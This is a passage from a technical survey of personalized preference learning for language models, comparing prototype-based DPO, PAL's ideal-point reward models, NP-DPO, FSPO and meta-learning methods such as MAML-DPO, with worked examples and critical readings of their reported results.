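Storage hardly matters at PRISM's scale. At two bytes per number, the free vectors occupy 123 megabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter model, but with a million people they would occupy 82 gigabytes. Needing fewer labels is the more important saving, since a few comparisons from one person provide very little information about 40,960 unknowns and rather more about ten. Even so, the form made no measurable difference in the PRISM test, where the best version of P-DPO, with 100 prototypes, beat the one with free vectors by one comparison out of 76.

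### Choosing the number of prototypes

With too few prototypes, people with different tastes have to share one. In *PAL*, a reward-modelling method described below, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 people in three groups, with 100 comparisons from each person. Test accuracy was 72.2% with one prototype, 84.0% with two and 91.3% with three. In their plot of the two-prototype solution, one prototype lay close to one group's true position and the other roughly halfway between the remaining two groups. Those two groups shared a compromise that suited neither, much as a whole population does under ordinary DPO.

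Using too many prototypes also causes problems, because each person's labels then have to determine more weights. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in the first version of *PAL*, found that modelling diverse preferences could even lower accuracy when there were too few labels per person. *PAL* recommends choosing $K$ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out labels. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), which proposes a rival reward model, notes that $K$ has to be chosen in addition to the dimension of the preference space. Even setting $K$ to the true number of groups can fail, as it did for P-DPO with two prototypes in the length experiment.

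### Ideal points

The ideal-point model comes from psychometrics, the measurement of mental quantities such as attitudes and preferences. Clyde Coombs proposed it in 1950. It places the options and the person in the same space and assumes that the person prefers whichever option lies nearer to their own position, the ideal point. If a network $\varphi$ turns a prompt and an output into a position in that space, the reward is the negative squared distance:

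$$r(x,y,u) = -\lVert \varphi(x,y) - a_u \rVert^2.$$

Combined with the logistic function, this reward still gives a Bradley–Terry model. The new assumption is that the reward peaks at $a_u$ and falls off in every direction.

For example, a person might want an answer of about 150 words and be offered answers of 50, 150 and 400 words. If length in hundreds of words is the only dimension, the answers lie at 0.5, 1.5 and 4, and the person's ideal point is 1.5. The reward is the negative squared distance from that point, so the three answers get −1, 0 and −6.25. The person would pick the 150-word answer over the 50-word one 73% of the time and over the 400-word one 99.8% of the time. A reward that only rises or only falls with length could not describe this person, because it would always rank the 150-word answer second.

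Multiplying out the square shows what is personal in this reward:

$$-\lVert \varphi - a_u \rVert^2 = 2\langle \varphi, a_u\rangle - \lVert \varphi \rVert^2 - \lVert a_u \rVert^2.$$

The last term depends only on the person, so it cancels when the model compares two answers. The remaining terms are an inner product with the person's vector and $-\lVert\varphi\rVert^2$, which is the same for everyone. The table shows this for the person who wants 150 words and another who wants 400.

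| Answer | Shared term | Personal term, ideal 150 | Score, ideal 150 | Personal term, ideal 400 | Score, ideal 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | −0.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 150 words | −2.25 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 12 | 9.75 |
| 400 words | −16 | 12 | −4 | 32 | 16 |

Each personal term is linear in length. Adding the shared term, which curves downwards, allows the reward to peak at 150 words for one person and at 400 for the other. The shared term is the same for everyone, so any disagreement between two people about a pair comes from the inner product alone. Their reward gaps differ by $2\langle \varphi_1 - \varphi_2,\, a_u - a_v\rangle$.

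The distance formula restricts a model very little if $\varphi$ is a flexible network. The network can use a spare dimension, in which every person's coordinate is zero, to adjust $\lVert\varphi\rVert^2$ separately for each answer. This lets a distance reproduce any bounded reward that consists of an inner product and a shared term. A deep network that takes a free vector as input can also learn a reward that peaks in the middle. The ideal-point form is therefore mainly a prior assumption, and it should help most when the network is small or labels are scarce.

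In a small space, the assumption excludes some people. Suppose Ana and Ben both want 150 words, but Ana chooses carefully and Ben often clicks at random. The one-dimensional model gives them the same ideal point, so it predicts the same choices for both. *PAL* allows the function that turns reward gaps into probabilities to differ between people, which would tell Ana and Ben apart, but its equations leave this option out for simplicity.

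### How PAL combines ideal points with prototypes

PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, learns a reward model for each person from preference pairs. It doesn't train a policy. Its first variant, PAL-A, gives each person an ideal point that is a blend of $K$ prototype points:

$$a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\, p_k, \qquad w_{uk} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk} = 1.$$

A network $f$ maps the prompt and output together into the preference space and maps the ideal point into the same space. The reward depends on the squared distance between the two results. (The papers define the reward as the distance itself, so there a smaller reward is better.)

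In each training step, the algorithm draws a batch of comparisons from different people, blends the prototypes into each person's ideal point, computes the two distances, and adjusts the network, the prototypes and each person's weights to reduce the loss. For a new person, it freezes the network and prototypes and fits only that person's weights.

In PAL-A, a person's ideal point is the same for every prompt. The second variant, PAL-B, makes it depend on the prompt. Each prototype is a function $g_k$ that turns a prompt into a direction. PAL-B blends these directions using the person's weights $w_{uk}$, giving $z_u(x) = \sum_k w_{uk}\, g_k(x)$, and compares the result with the output through the inner product $\langle f(y), z_u(x)\rangle$. It could therefore learn that someone wants short answers to work questions and long ones to questions about history.

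PAL-B scales every output's vector to length 1, so the shared term $-\lVert f(y)\rVert^2$ is constant and drops out of comparisons, which changes the effect of blending prototypes. In PAL-A with a linear network, a person who is 71% a prototype that prefers 50 words and 29% one that prefers 400 words has an ideal point at 150 words. In PAL-B, blending two prototypes equally gives a zero vector if they point in exactly opposite directions, and the model then predicts indifference between all answers. If the directions are less than opposite, the blend can still score highest for an answer in between.

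Both variants are limited, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because a blend always lies within the convex hull of the prototypes, which is the region they enclose. If the prototypes' ideal lengths are 50 and 400 words, the closest the model can get to a new person who wants 800 words is 400. Training can push the prototypes outwards to cover the people in the data, but the training objective doesn't reward covering anyone beyond them.

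### What PAL's results support

PAL's main language test used the TL;DR data from P-DPO's length experiment, with the same ten workers, 20,969 training pairs and 4,921 test pairs. PAL-B with two prototypes reached 92.8% accuracy (a mean over five runs, with a standard deviation of about one point), compared with 91.1% for P-DPO with five prototypes. PAL trained all of the about 350 million parameters in the underlying language model, OPT-350M.

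The comparison is imperfect because PAL is a reward model, built only to rank, whereas P-DPO's accuracy is a by-product of training a model that writes summaries. The abstract of the 2025 paper wrongly gives PAL 100 times fewer parameters than P-DPO. The paper's results list 352 million for PAL and 6.7 billion for P-DPO, a factor of 19, and the *PAL* project page gives a factor of 20. These figures count all parameters, but P-DPO trains only an adapter and the soft prompts, so it may well train fewer parameters than PAL.

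PAL-A, which gives each person a fixed ideal point, was also harder to train than PAL-B, whose ideal points depend on the prompt. When Chen and colleagues froze OPT-350M and trained only a two-layer network on top, PAL-A scored 52.9%, barely better than guessing, while PAL-B scored 79.5%. Replacing OPT with DistilBERT, whose sentence embeddings may suit the task better, raised PAL-A to 73.0%. Training all of OPT-350M raised PAL-A to 90.0%. PAL's best results are therefore not strong evidence for representing each person as a fixed ideal point.

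To test PAL-B on new users, Chen and colleagues took 31 other workers, assigned 70% of them to prefer long summaries and the rest short ones, and fitted each person's weights to ten labels. They compare PAL-B's accuracy of 91.6% with 55.3% for P-DPO. But P-DPO used no labels from new users, so the 36-point gap mostly reflects the value of having ten labels and a way to use them.

A more informative comparison is between PAL with several prototypes and a model with one preference for everybody. All figures are test accuracies for people in the training data.

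| Data | Source of the disagreement | One shared preference | Several prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated points | Three artificial groups | 72.2% | 91.3% |
| TL;DR, length rule | Seven workers against three | 60.0% | 92.8% |
| Pick-a-Filter | Two groups with opposite colour tastes | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| TL;DR, original labels | The workers' own choices | 59.3% | 59.5–59.7% |

Pick-a-Filter consists of generated images to which Chen and colleagues added red or blue filters, with labels that favour one colour or the other depending on the group. They trained on 116,031 pairs and tested on 3,693. In the first three rows, the groups were deliberately built into the data. In the last row, from Chen and colleagues' 2024 version, the labels are natural and the gain from five or ten prototypes is less than half a point. Dong and colleagues likewise found little room for personalization in TL;DR's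 original labels.

Results were similar on Pick-a-Pic, the unaltered collection of people's choices between generated images. PAL-B scored 70.5% on 7,804 test pairs, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, an established reward model of about a billion parameters. That is impressive for a network of 6.3 million parameters on top of frozen embeddings, but PAL-B used $K = 1$, so the result doesn't come from modelling differences between people. There were few differences to learn, since people disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one person had labelled. Chen and colleagues attribute this to instructions that tell annotators what to look for, which leave little of the annotators' own taste in the labels.

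They also prove a bound on how much data PAL-A needs when its network is linear. If each output is a vector of $D$ numbers, earlier theory for separate ideal points required a number of labels per person that grows with $D$. With prototypes, that number grows with $K$ (ignoring constants and logarithms). This matches the intuition that everyone's labels can be pooled to learn the shared parts, so each person's own labels are needed only to learn their weights. But the bound requires the number of people to grow at least as fast as $D^2$, which for $D = 1{,}000$ suggests something like a million people. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the experiments succeeded with far fewer people, though on much simpler populations than the theorem allows.

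### From an ideal point to a policy loss

To get text from PAL, a developer needs a second step. They can use reinforcement learning against the person's reward model, or best-of-n sampling, in which an ordinary model writes several answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. Both options require the separate reward model that DPO removed.

In theory, nothing prevents an ideal-point reward from going into the DPO derivation. The best policy for person $u$ would be

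$$\pi^*(y \mid x,u) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(-\lVert\varphi(x,y) - a_u\rVert^2/\beta\big),$$

which is the reference policy multiplied by a bell curve centred on the ideal point. With $\beta = 1$ and equal reference probabilities for the three answers, the person who wants 150 words gets that length 73% of the time, 50 words 27% of the time and 400 words 0.1% of the time. An empty answer would have a reward of −2.25, lower than the 50-word answer's. So this policy has a reason not to fall silent, as P-DPO did for its minority workers. The protection depends on the labels, however. Someone who always picks the shorter of two real summaries gives no evidence of a lower limit, and the fitted ideal point could still end up at zero words.

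DPO computes the reward from the policy's log-ratios, and these need not behave like distances. Giving the model the coordinates of $a_u$ as a soft prompt would not solve this problem, because the network could use them in any way that fits the labels.

Prototypes offer a way in. If a person's point is a blend of prototype points in the space where the distances are measured, then

$$-\lVert\varphi - a_u\rVert^2 = -\sum_{k} w_{uk}\,\lVert\varphi - p_k\rVert^2 + c_u,$$

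where $c_u$ doesn't depend on the answer and cancels in comparisons. The person's reward is just the weighted average of the prototypes' rewards. In the length example, averaging the rewards of the "50 words" and "400 words" prototypes with weights of 71% and 29% gives −3.5, −2.5 and −8.75 for the three answers, so the 150-word answer comes first and the gaps are 1 and 6.25, as before.

A developer could therefore train one policy per prototype, for instance a single model with $K$ soft prompts. Let $s_k$ be the implicit reward of the policy for prototype $k$. The loss on a pair from person $u$ would be

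$$-\log \sigma\!\Big(\sum_k w_{uk}\,\big[s_k(x,y_w) - s_k(x,y_l)\big]\Big).$$

This has the form of a DPO loss, and the normalising sums still cancel, but every training pair has to pass through the model $K$ times. The person's own policy is also a product of the prototype policies, $\prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_{uk}}$, rescaled over all possible outputs. A model that generates one word at a time can only approximate that rescaling. The loss also doesn't constrain the shape of the prototype rewards. Making them true distances would require training $\varphi$ and the prototype points as well, with a penalty whenever $s_k$ differs from the distance it should match.

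No published method seems to put a person's ideal point into a DPO loss, though one may exist under another name. Two papers use similar terms. *EduAlign* (2025) trains educational models with Ideal-Point Policy Optimization, but its ideal point is the maximum score on every objective, the same for all users, and its loss is a clipped reinforcement-learning objective. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) trains a policy directly on distances, moving it closer to preferred stretches of behaviour than to rejected ones, but it has no separate point for each person.

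### What the coordinates mean

The training loss gives no reason to read the coordinates of a learned vector as separate preferences, such as one for length and another for friendliness, because many different sets of vectors produce exactly the same predictions. Statisticians call such coordinates unidentifiable.

For an inner-product reward $\langle \psi(x,y), v_u\rangle$ and any invertible matrix $T$, replacing every person's vector $v_u$ by $Tv_u$ and every output's vector $\psi$ by $(T^{-1})^{\top}\psi$ leaves all the rewards unchanged. But it can change who is closest to whom. If Ana's vector is (1, 1), Ben's is (1, 2) and Carla's is (3, 1), Ben is closer to Ana than Carla is. If we then multiply every person's second coordinate by 10 and divide every output's second coordinate by 10, the model makes the same predictions, but Carla is now closer to Ana than Ben is.

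The ideal-point model uses distances, which leave less freedom to change the coordinates without changing the predictions. Shifting or rotating the people and the outputs together changes neither the predictions nor who is near whom. But rotating the axes by 45 degrees would turn "length" and "formality" into two mixtures of both, so a single coordinate still has no meaning on its own.

PAL-A with a linear network on frozen embeddings is a partial exception. If the network is $f(x) = Ax$, the rewards depend on $A$ only through $A^{\top}A$, so rotating the preference space doesn't change them. But the ideal points are in the frozen embedding space, where they can't rotate. Enough varied comparisons therefore determine the ideal points if $A^{\top}A$ is invertible. This is presumably why Chen and colleagues could recover the true positions in their simulations. The advantage disappears once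 training also changes the embeddings.

Prototype weights are no easier to interpret. Suppose everyone in the data wants between 100 and 300 words. Prototypes at 100 and 300 fit these people perfectly, and so do prototypes at 0 and 300. Someone who wants 150 words has a 75% weight on the shorter prototype in the first model and 50% in the second. P-DPO allows weights to be any real numbers, which makes the ambiguity greater because many different sets of prototypes span the same set of possible embeddings.

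A soft prompt has fewer exact symmetries of this kind, because the language model's frozen weights process the vectors and a small adapter can't undo every transformation. Two training runs can still produce different vectors that lead to much the same answers, so it is safer to compare two people by having the model predict each person's choices on the same set of pairs and counting how often the predictions differ. A developer can find out what a direction in the embedding space does by moving a vector along it and reading the resulting answers.

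## How can a language model adapt to a new person from a few comparisons?

P-DPO's table of offsets has no row for a new user. Its training doesn't prepare the model for fitting a new offset, because the loss never measures how well an offset fitted to five of a user's labels predicts a sixth.

A network called an encoder can instead compute a person's representation from a few of their preference pairs, known as context pairs. The encoder's weights are the same for everyone, so it also works for people who weren't in the training data. Developers need identifiers only during training, to group pairs by person.

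### Learning to predict the next choice

Each training step draws a set of context pairs and a set of target pairs from one person's data. The model receives the context pairs with their labels, and the loss measures how well it predicts the labels of the target pairs. The next step uses a different person, or the same person with a different split. This is a form of meta-learning, in which each person counts as a small learning task and the model trains on many such tasks.

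The prediction that minimises this loss averages over the kinds of people in the population, giving more weight to the kinds that better fit the context pairs. Suppose 70% of people prefer long answers, 30% prefer short ones, and everyone follows their preference 80% of the time.

| Context pairs | Probability that the person prefers long answers | Probability that the next choice is the longer answer |
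|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 62% |
| One choice of the longer answer | 90% | 74% |
| One choice of the shorter answer | 37% | 42% |
| Two choices of the shorter answer | 13% | 28% |

A network trained on enough people and splits will approach this rule without being programmed to, because any other use of the context pairs gives a higher expected loss. With no context pairs, the best prediction is the one for the population as a whole, so the model predicts the majority's preference, as ordinary DPO does.

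No pair must appear in both the context and the targets, because the model can then lower its loss by copying the label without learning anything about the person. A context pair and a different target pair can cause the same problem when they share an answer.

### NP-DPO: an encoder that adjusts the policy's layers

Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, trained a policy this way and called the method NP-DPO. NP stands for neural process, a type of network that maps a set of observations to predictions. Their encoder processes each context pair separately, averages the results and processes the average:

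$$z = h_2\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h_1\big(y_w^{(j)},\, y_l^{(j)}\big)\right).$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are small networks, and each $y$ includes the prompt it answers. The average has the same dimension for any number of pairs and doesn't depend on their order. But it also doesn't reflect how many pairs there were, since ten pairs with identical encodings give the same $z$ as one of them. Kobalczyk and colleagues' published formula for their language experiments uses a sum, which does reflect the number of pairs, and adds an attention layer that lets the encoding of one pair depend on the others. The inputs in those experiments are frozen Llama 3 8B embeddings of the prompts and answers, and $z$ has 256 numbers.

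Feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, then turns $z$ into changes in the policy. Let $o_m$ be the output of the policy's $m$-th attention block, the part of a layer that combines information from different words. FiLM replaces it with

$$o_m' = \gamma_m(z) \odot o_m + \delta_m(z).$$

Both $\gamma_m$ and $\delta_m$ are linear functions of $z$ that supply a scale and a shift for every number in $o_m$. A value of 2 with a scale of 1.5 and a shift of −0.5, for example, becomes 2.5. An attention block ends with a multiplication by a weight matrix $W$, and scaling its output has the same effect as scaling the rows of that matrix, because $\gamma \odot (Wh) = (\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W)\,h$. Each person therefore gets what amounts to their own version of the model's weights, although one network produces all the versions. (Other networks generate a whole low-rank adapter for each person.)

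The loss is the personalized DPO loss with the context pairs $C$ in place of the identifier:

$$s_\theta(x,y,C) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x,C) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w,C) - s_\theta(x,y_l,C)\big)\big].$$

The normalising sum cancels as before. One training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a user and draw between zero and six context pairs, along with a fixed number of target pairs (eight according to the main text, nine according to the appendix).
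2. Encode the context pairs as $z$ and compute the scales and shifts for every layer.
3. Run the adjusted policy on the target pairs and compute the loss.
4. Update the encoder, the FiLM functions and the policy's low-rank adapter together.

Some training steps have no context pairs. Like the second term in P-DPO's loss, these steps train the model to answer unknown people. Kobalczyk and colleagues follow a convention for neural processes and include the context pairs among the targets during training, so part of the loss rewards copying from the context. They measure test accuracy only on pairs outside the context.

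### Helpful or honest

For their language test, Kobalczyk and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI scored each answer separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They simulated two kinds of user, one who always picks the more helpful answer and one who always picks the more honest one. They kept only the pairs on which these two users disagree, which left 28,763 pairs for training and 3,509 for testing. The policy was Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters.

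The two kinds of user in this data always disagree, so a model that doesn't distinguish between them must average 50% accuracy, as ordinary DPO did. NP-DPO's implicit reward became more accurate for both kinds as the number of context pairs grew. With ten pairs, a reward model with the same encoder almost matched separate reward models for each kind of user, and Kobalczyk and colleagues describe the policy's results as similar. The method also adapted to a third kind of user, who values truthfulness.

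This shows that an encoder and FiLM can steer a language model, but the test is easy. Each training step creates a new user of one of two kinds, so the encoder only has to tell the two kinds apart, and two separately trained policies would serve this population just as well. Every context pair also helps the encoder distinguish them, because only conflicting pairs were kept. Kobalczyk and colleagues also simulated users who weigh helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness in any proportion, and accuracy improved across the whole range, but they ran that experiment only with reward models.

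The policy test also measures only how the implicit reward ranks existing answers. Ranking answers well doesn't guarantee good text, as P-DPO's empty summaries showed. Kobalczyk and colleagues describe the dataset as simplistic and the model as small, and call for larger tests before anyone deploys such a policy. They regard FiLM as a prototype that a more parameter-efficient design could replace.

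### FSPO: putting the pairs into the prompt

A language model can read the context pairs in its prompt, so it doesn't need a separate encoder. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use the pairs this way in *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization). The prompt lists a few earlier questions, each with two answers and a mark for the one the person preferred, followed by the new question.

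Training has two stages. The first is supervised and raises the probability of the preferred answer to the new question, given the context pairs. The second compares the two answers with a preference loss. Singh and colleagues mainly use IPO, the relative of DPO with a finite target gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

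With the recommended $\beta$ of 0.005, the training target is a gap of exactly 100 between the log-ratios. A version with the DPO loss did almost as well.

If the context pairs are part of the prompt $x$, the reference policy presumably receives them too. Then, unlike in P-DPO and NP-DPO, the penalty doesn't apply to adjustments the starting model would make anyway when given the pairs.

Putting the pairs in the prompt also lets the model use them differently for each question. NP-DPO computes $z$ before the new question arrives, so it uses the same 256 numbers for questions about travel and cooking. FSPO's model processes the new question together with all the context pairs, so it can give more weight to an earlier choice about travel when the question is about travel. However, its answer may depend on the order of the pairs, which doesn't affect an average or a sum.

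### Building 1,500 synthetic people

Singh and colleagues wanted many consistent labels from each of many people, and found no public dataset that offered them. They generated more than a million preferences with language models instead, in three domains: reviews of films and books, explanations for different levels of education, and general questions. The last domain, called Roleplay, has 1,500 synthetic users and is the one they later tested on real people. (One sentence in the paper calls these 1,500 users real, but they are all synthetic.)

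Singh and colleagues started with combinations of age, gender and location, and generated 30 short personas for each. GPT-4o wrote questions, some that anyone might ask and others tied to a trait, such as questions about retirement. To get answers that differed, they had a model list several viewpoints on a question and then write an answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, the viewpoints might be watching videos, using a recipe book or taking a class. Doing this and using several models lowered the average similarity between answers to the same question from 0.94 to 0.71, where identical texts score 1.

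Short personas caused inconsistent labels. A persona that didn't mention diet might prefer vegan cakes in one pair and a steakhouse in another. To fix this, GPT-4o went through a set of pairs for each persona. When the description didn't determine which answer the person would prefer, GPT-4o picked one at random and added a detail to the description to justify it. It then relabelled the person's pairs using the finished description. This refinement reduced the average entropy of the labels for a given persona and pair from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. If the model labelled the same pair repeatedly, those values would correspond to a 66–34 split before refinement and about 97–3 after.

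Singh and colleagues also showed the judge each pair in both orders and dropped any pair where its choice changed with the order. They checked how often users disagreed and regenerated data when disagreement was too high, because a model can only apply what it learns from one person to another if people have something in common. The resulting simulated users are far more consistent than real people, so what the model has learned about interpreting context pairs may not carry over fully to someone who clicks carelessly.

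### What the context pairs add

The policy was Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. GPT-4o used each synthetic user's description to compare the policy's answers with those of the untrained model. The users and questions in this test were not in the training data.

| Method on Roleplay | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Untrained model with the context pairs in its prompt | 63.2% |
| Supervised training with context pairs | 62.8% |
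| VPL | 67.3% |
| IPO without context pairs | 72.4% |
| FSPO with the DPO loss | 81.3% |
| FSPO with the IPO loss | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a generated description | 90.3% |
| Untrained model with the true description | 90.9% |

The fourth row is the most informative. It shows that a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences, with no information about the individual, won 72.4% of the time. FSPO's win rate is 32.6 points above an even 50%, so about 22 of those points can be gained without personalization. Some of the 22 probably come from the training answers, many of which larger models wrote. The remaining 10 points are a better estimate of what the context pairs contribute.

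Variational preference learning (VPL), an earlier method that encodes a person's preference pairs as a vector, did much worse than FSPO here, and worse even than the impersonal model. This is some evidence that putting the pairs in the prompt works better than encoding them, but VPL differs from NP-DPO, and Singh and colleagues tested it in a setting they designed.

In the best version of FSPO, the model first writes a description of the user from the context pairs, then uses both the description and the pairs to answer. Singh and colleagues trained it to write descriptions close to the true one. For a 53-year-old travel blogger who enjoyed dark humour, the model described someone who values nature and human connection over technology and possessions. This description is vague and omits the travel and the humour, but across all users, such descriptions raised the win rate to within a point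 of the rate achieved with the true description.

Results in the other domains followed the same order. When explaining things to users at five school levels, FSPO won 97.8% of comparisons, compared with 92.4% for prompting the untrained model with the pairs. With 550 users of mixed expertise, the figures were 91.8% and 81.4%. With eight pairs, FSPO reached 80.4% on reviews for the kinds of user in the training data and 73.6% for combinations that were not in it, such as someone who wants reviews both short and negative.

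Singh and colleagues varied the amount of data on Roleplay in two ways.

| Context pairs | Win rate | Share of each user's training data | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7% | 10% | 70.1% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 25% | 69.5% |
| 4 | 72.1% | 50% | 78.3% |
| 8 | 82.6% | 100% | 82.6% |

The FSPO paper describes this as steady improvement, which is accurate apart from a small dip between 10% and 25% of the data. But FSPO only matches the impersonal model's 72.4% with four context pairs, and does worse with one or two. On this test, personalization starts to help somewhere between four and eight pairs. It is unclear why a model with one pair should do worse than a model with none, since it could ignore the pair. A row for zero pairs might have explained this, but the ablation doesn't include one.

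### Fifty real people

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people, balanced across genders and continents, through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person first chose between two answers for each of nine questions. For eleven further questions, they picked the better of two answers, one from FSPO and one from another model. Nine binary choices can form only 512 patterns, so the researchers could prepare FSPO's answers in advance.

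FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons against the untrained model and 72.3% against a model with supervised training on the same kind of answers. To remove other differences, Singh and colleagues asked the untrained model for answers of about the same length, around 250 words, without special formatting, and matched the number of viewpoints in the two answers.

The significance test for FSPO treats every verdict as independent, although each person gave up to eleven. If one person's verdicts have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the 95% interval around 68.2% runs from roughly 61% to 75%. FSPO's lead is still clear after this correction.

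The study shows that real people like FSPO's answers, but not that they like them because the answers suit them personally. The 50 participants did not compare FSPO with the impersonal IPO model, which learned from pooled preferences and beat the untrained model 72.4% of the time with synthetic judges. An impersonal model might also have scored about 68% with these participants. Comparing FSPO with the IPO model, and with FSPO answers based on another participant's nine choices, would settle whether personalization produced the lead.

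A smaller test on PRISM's real conversations does include the impersonal model. FSPO's implicit reward predicted held-out choices with 82.8% accuracy, against 61.7% for IPO without context pairs. This large gap may not come entirely from learning individual preferences. PRISM's participants often judged several answers to one prompt together, so a single judgement can yield several pairs with the same winning answer. If one of those pairs was in the context and another was the target, the model could recognise the winner without learning anything about the person. Singh and colleagues do not say how they separated the pairs.

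### An initial policy that adapts quickly

An encoder or a prompt can adapt the model to a new person without changing any stored weights. The other option is to run DPO on that person's preference pairs, beginning with a policy trained to be a good starting point.

The standard method is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML. For each task $\tau$, an inner step adapts the shared weights $\theta$ to one part of the task's data:

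$$\theta_\tau = \theta - \alpha\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, D_\tau^{\text{in}}).$$

An outer step then changes $\theta$ so that the adapted weights do better on another part:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_\tau;\, D_\tau^{\text{out}})\big].$$

This again splits the comparisons into context and target sets, but uses a gradient step instead of the encoder. The exact outer gradient requires second derivatives. A first-order version omits them and applies the gradient computed at the adapted weights to the shared weights.

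A model with a single weight $w$ shows how this differs from ordinary pooled training. Ana's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, which is lowest at $w = 0$, and Ben's is $2(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at $w = 1$. Each gets one gradient step with $\alpha = 0.2$.

| Training | Starting weight | Combined loss before adapting | Combined loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| MAML, first-order | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
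| MAML, exact | 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.06 |

Ben's loss is steep, so one step takes the model most of the way to his optimum from any of these starting points. Ana's loss is shallow and her step is small, so MAML sets the starting weight closer to her optimum. This gives the two of them a higher combined loss before adaptation but a lower one after each has adapted.

Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, used the DPO loss in this scheme and called the method MAML-DPO. Each of their tasks is a language rather than a person. They trained on several languages with plenty of preference data, then adapted the policy to a new language with 100 preference pairs. Their main control, multitask DPO, used the same multilingual data without the inner step. They used a separately trained reward model to compare each policy's answers to 1,000 prompts with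 the untrained model's answers.

| Model | New language | MAML-DPO | Multitask DPO | DPO on the 100 pairs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Arabic | 75.4% | 61.1% | 53.7% |
| Gemma 3 270M | Slovak | 79.7% | 70.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 270M | Indonesian | 76.9% | 63.6% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 3 270M | Malayalam | 65.0% | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 270M | Kannada | 78.4% | 57.4% | 59.3% |
| Gemma 3 270M | French | 66.9% | 66.3% | 53.8% |
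| Gemma 3 270M | Catalan | 70.6% | 69.8% | 63.5% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | French | 59.9% | 58.5% | 52.1% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Catalan | 55.9% | 53.6% | 50.4% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Romanian | 62.8% | 58.2% | 57.3% |

MAML-DPO comes first in every row. It beats multitask DPO by 8 to 21 points on languages unrelated to the Romance languages it was trained on, but that result comes from a very small model. With the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM, tested on Romance languages, the lead is only 1 to 5 points. The 33.4-point improvement in the paper's abstract matches a version that meta-trains a reward model, not MAML-DPO. With 40,000 pairs in the new language, multitask DPO overtook MAML-DPO on BLOOM in all three languages, as one would expect, since the starting point matters less with more data.

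Languages are an imperfect stand-in for people. A prompt in Romanian shows that the answer should be in Romanian, so one policy could in principle serve every language without adaptation, but two people with opposite tastes can type the same prompt. Part of the gain is also in basic competence. In one example, the untrained Gemma model answered a Romanian question in English, while MAML-DPO's answer was mostly in Romanian but still malformed. The method has yet to be tested with 100 pairs from one person, let alone ten.

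*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced Meta Reward Modeling, which applies the same idea to people's rewards. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of $K$ shared base reward functions, much like a mix of prototypes. The inner step changes only the $K$ weights, starting from shared initial values, and the outer step improves those initial values and the base functions. The outer step also gives extra weight to people whose losses stay high, so that the model does not neglect unusual tastes. This extra weight is wasted on anyone whose loss is high because they label at random. As with PAL, the result is a reward model, so generating text takes a second step.

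### The cost of a newcomer, and the case of no pairs

These methods do their work for a new person at different times.

| Method | Work for a newcomer | What the system keeps for each person | Starting point with no pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP-DPO | One pass through the encoder | 256 numbers | Covered by training |
| FSPO | None in advance, but every prompt is longer | The text of the pairs | Not covered by training with four or eight pairs |
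| MAML-DPO | A DPO run | Adapted weights | The initial policy |
| Meta Reward Modeling | A few gradient steps on $K$ weights | $K$ numbers | The initial weights |

NP-DPO takes the least compute to run. The encoder processes each context pair once, and the system can store the resulting vector and reuse it for every later prompt. FSPO needs no preparation, but eight pairs of 250-word answers add about 4,000 words to each request. Singh and colleagues suggest storing the generated description and using it instead of the pairs, which would shorten the prompt but lose any information the description leaves out.

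MAML-DPO takes far more computation per person. Lin and colleagues report 23 hours on one H200 graphics processor for the one-time initial training of BLOOM, and half an hour for each adaptation to 100 pairs. Adapting to a thousand new people would take 500 hours of processor time. The adapted weights can store more about a person than 256 numbers can, but the extra capacity helps only if the person has supplied enough labels to make use of it.

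Before a new user has made any choices, these methods can at best serve the population as a whole. NP-DPO trains for this case directly. In a toy problem with two kinds of user, Kobalczyk and colleagues found that the reward-model version scored 75.2% with no context pairs, the same as a model without an encoder. FSPO's results on Roleplay suggest that an impersonal model is the better choice until a person has labelled more than four pairs.

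A MAML starting point is the riskiest to use without adaptation, because its training objective measures only performance after adaptation. In the example with Ana and Ben, exact MAML's starting weight had more than three times the combined loss of the pooled weight before adaptation. A developer who uses MAML would also need to keep an ordinary DPO model for people who have not yet given any labels.

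## How many comparisons does it take to tell people apart?

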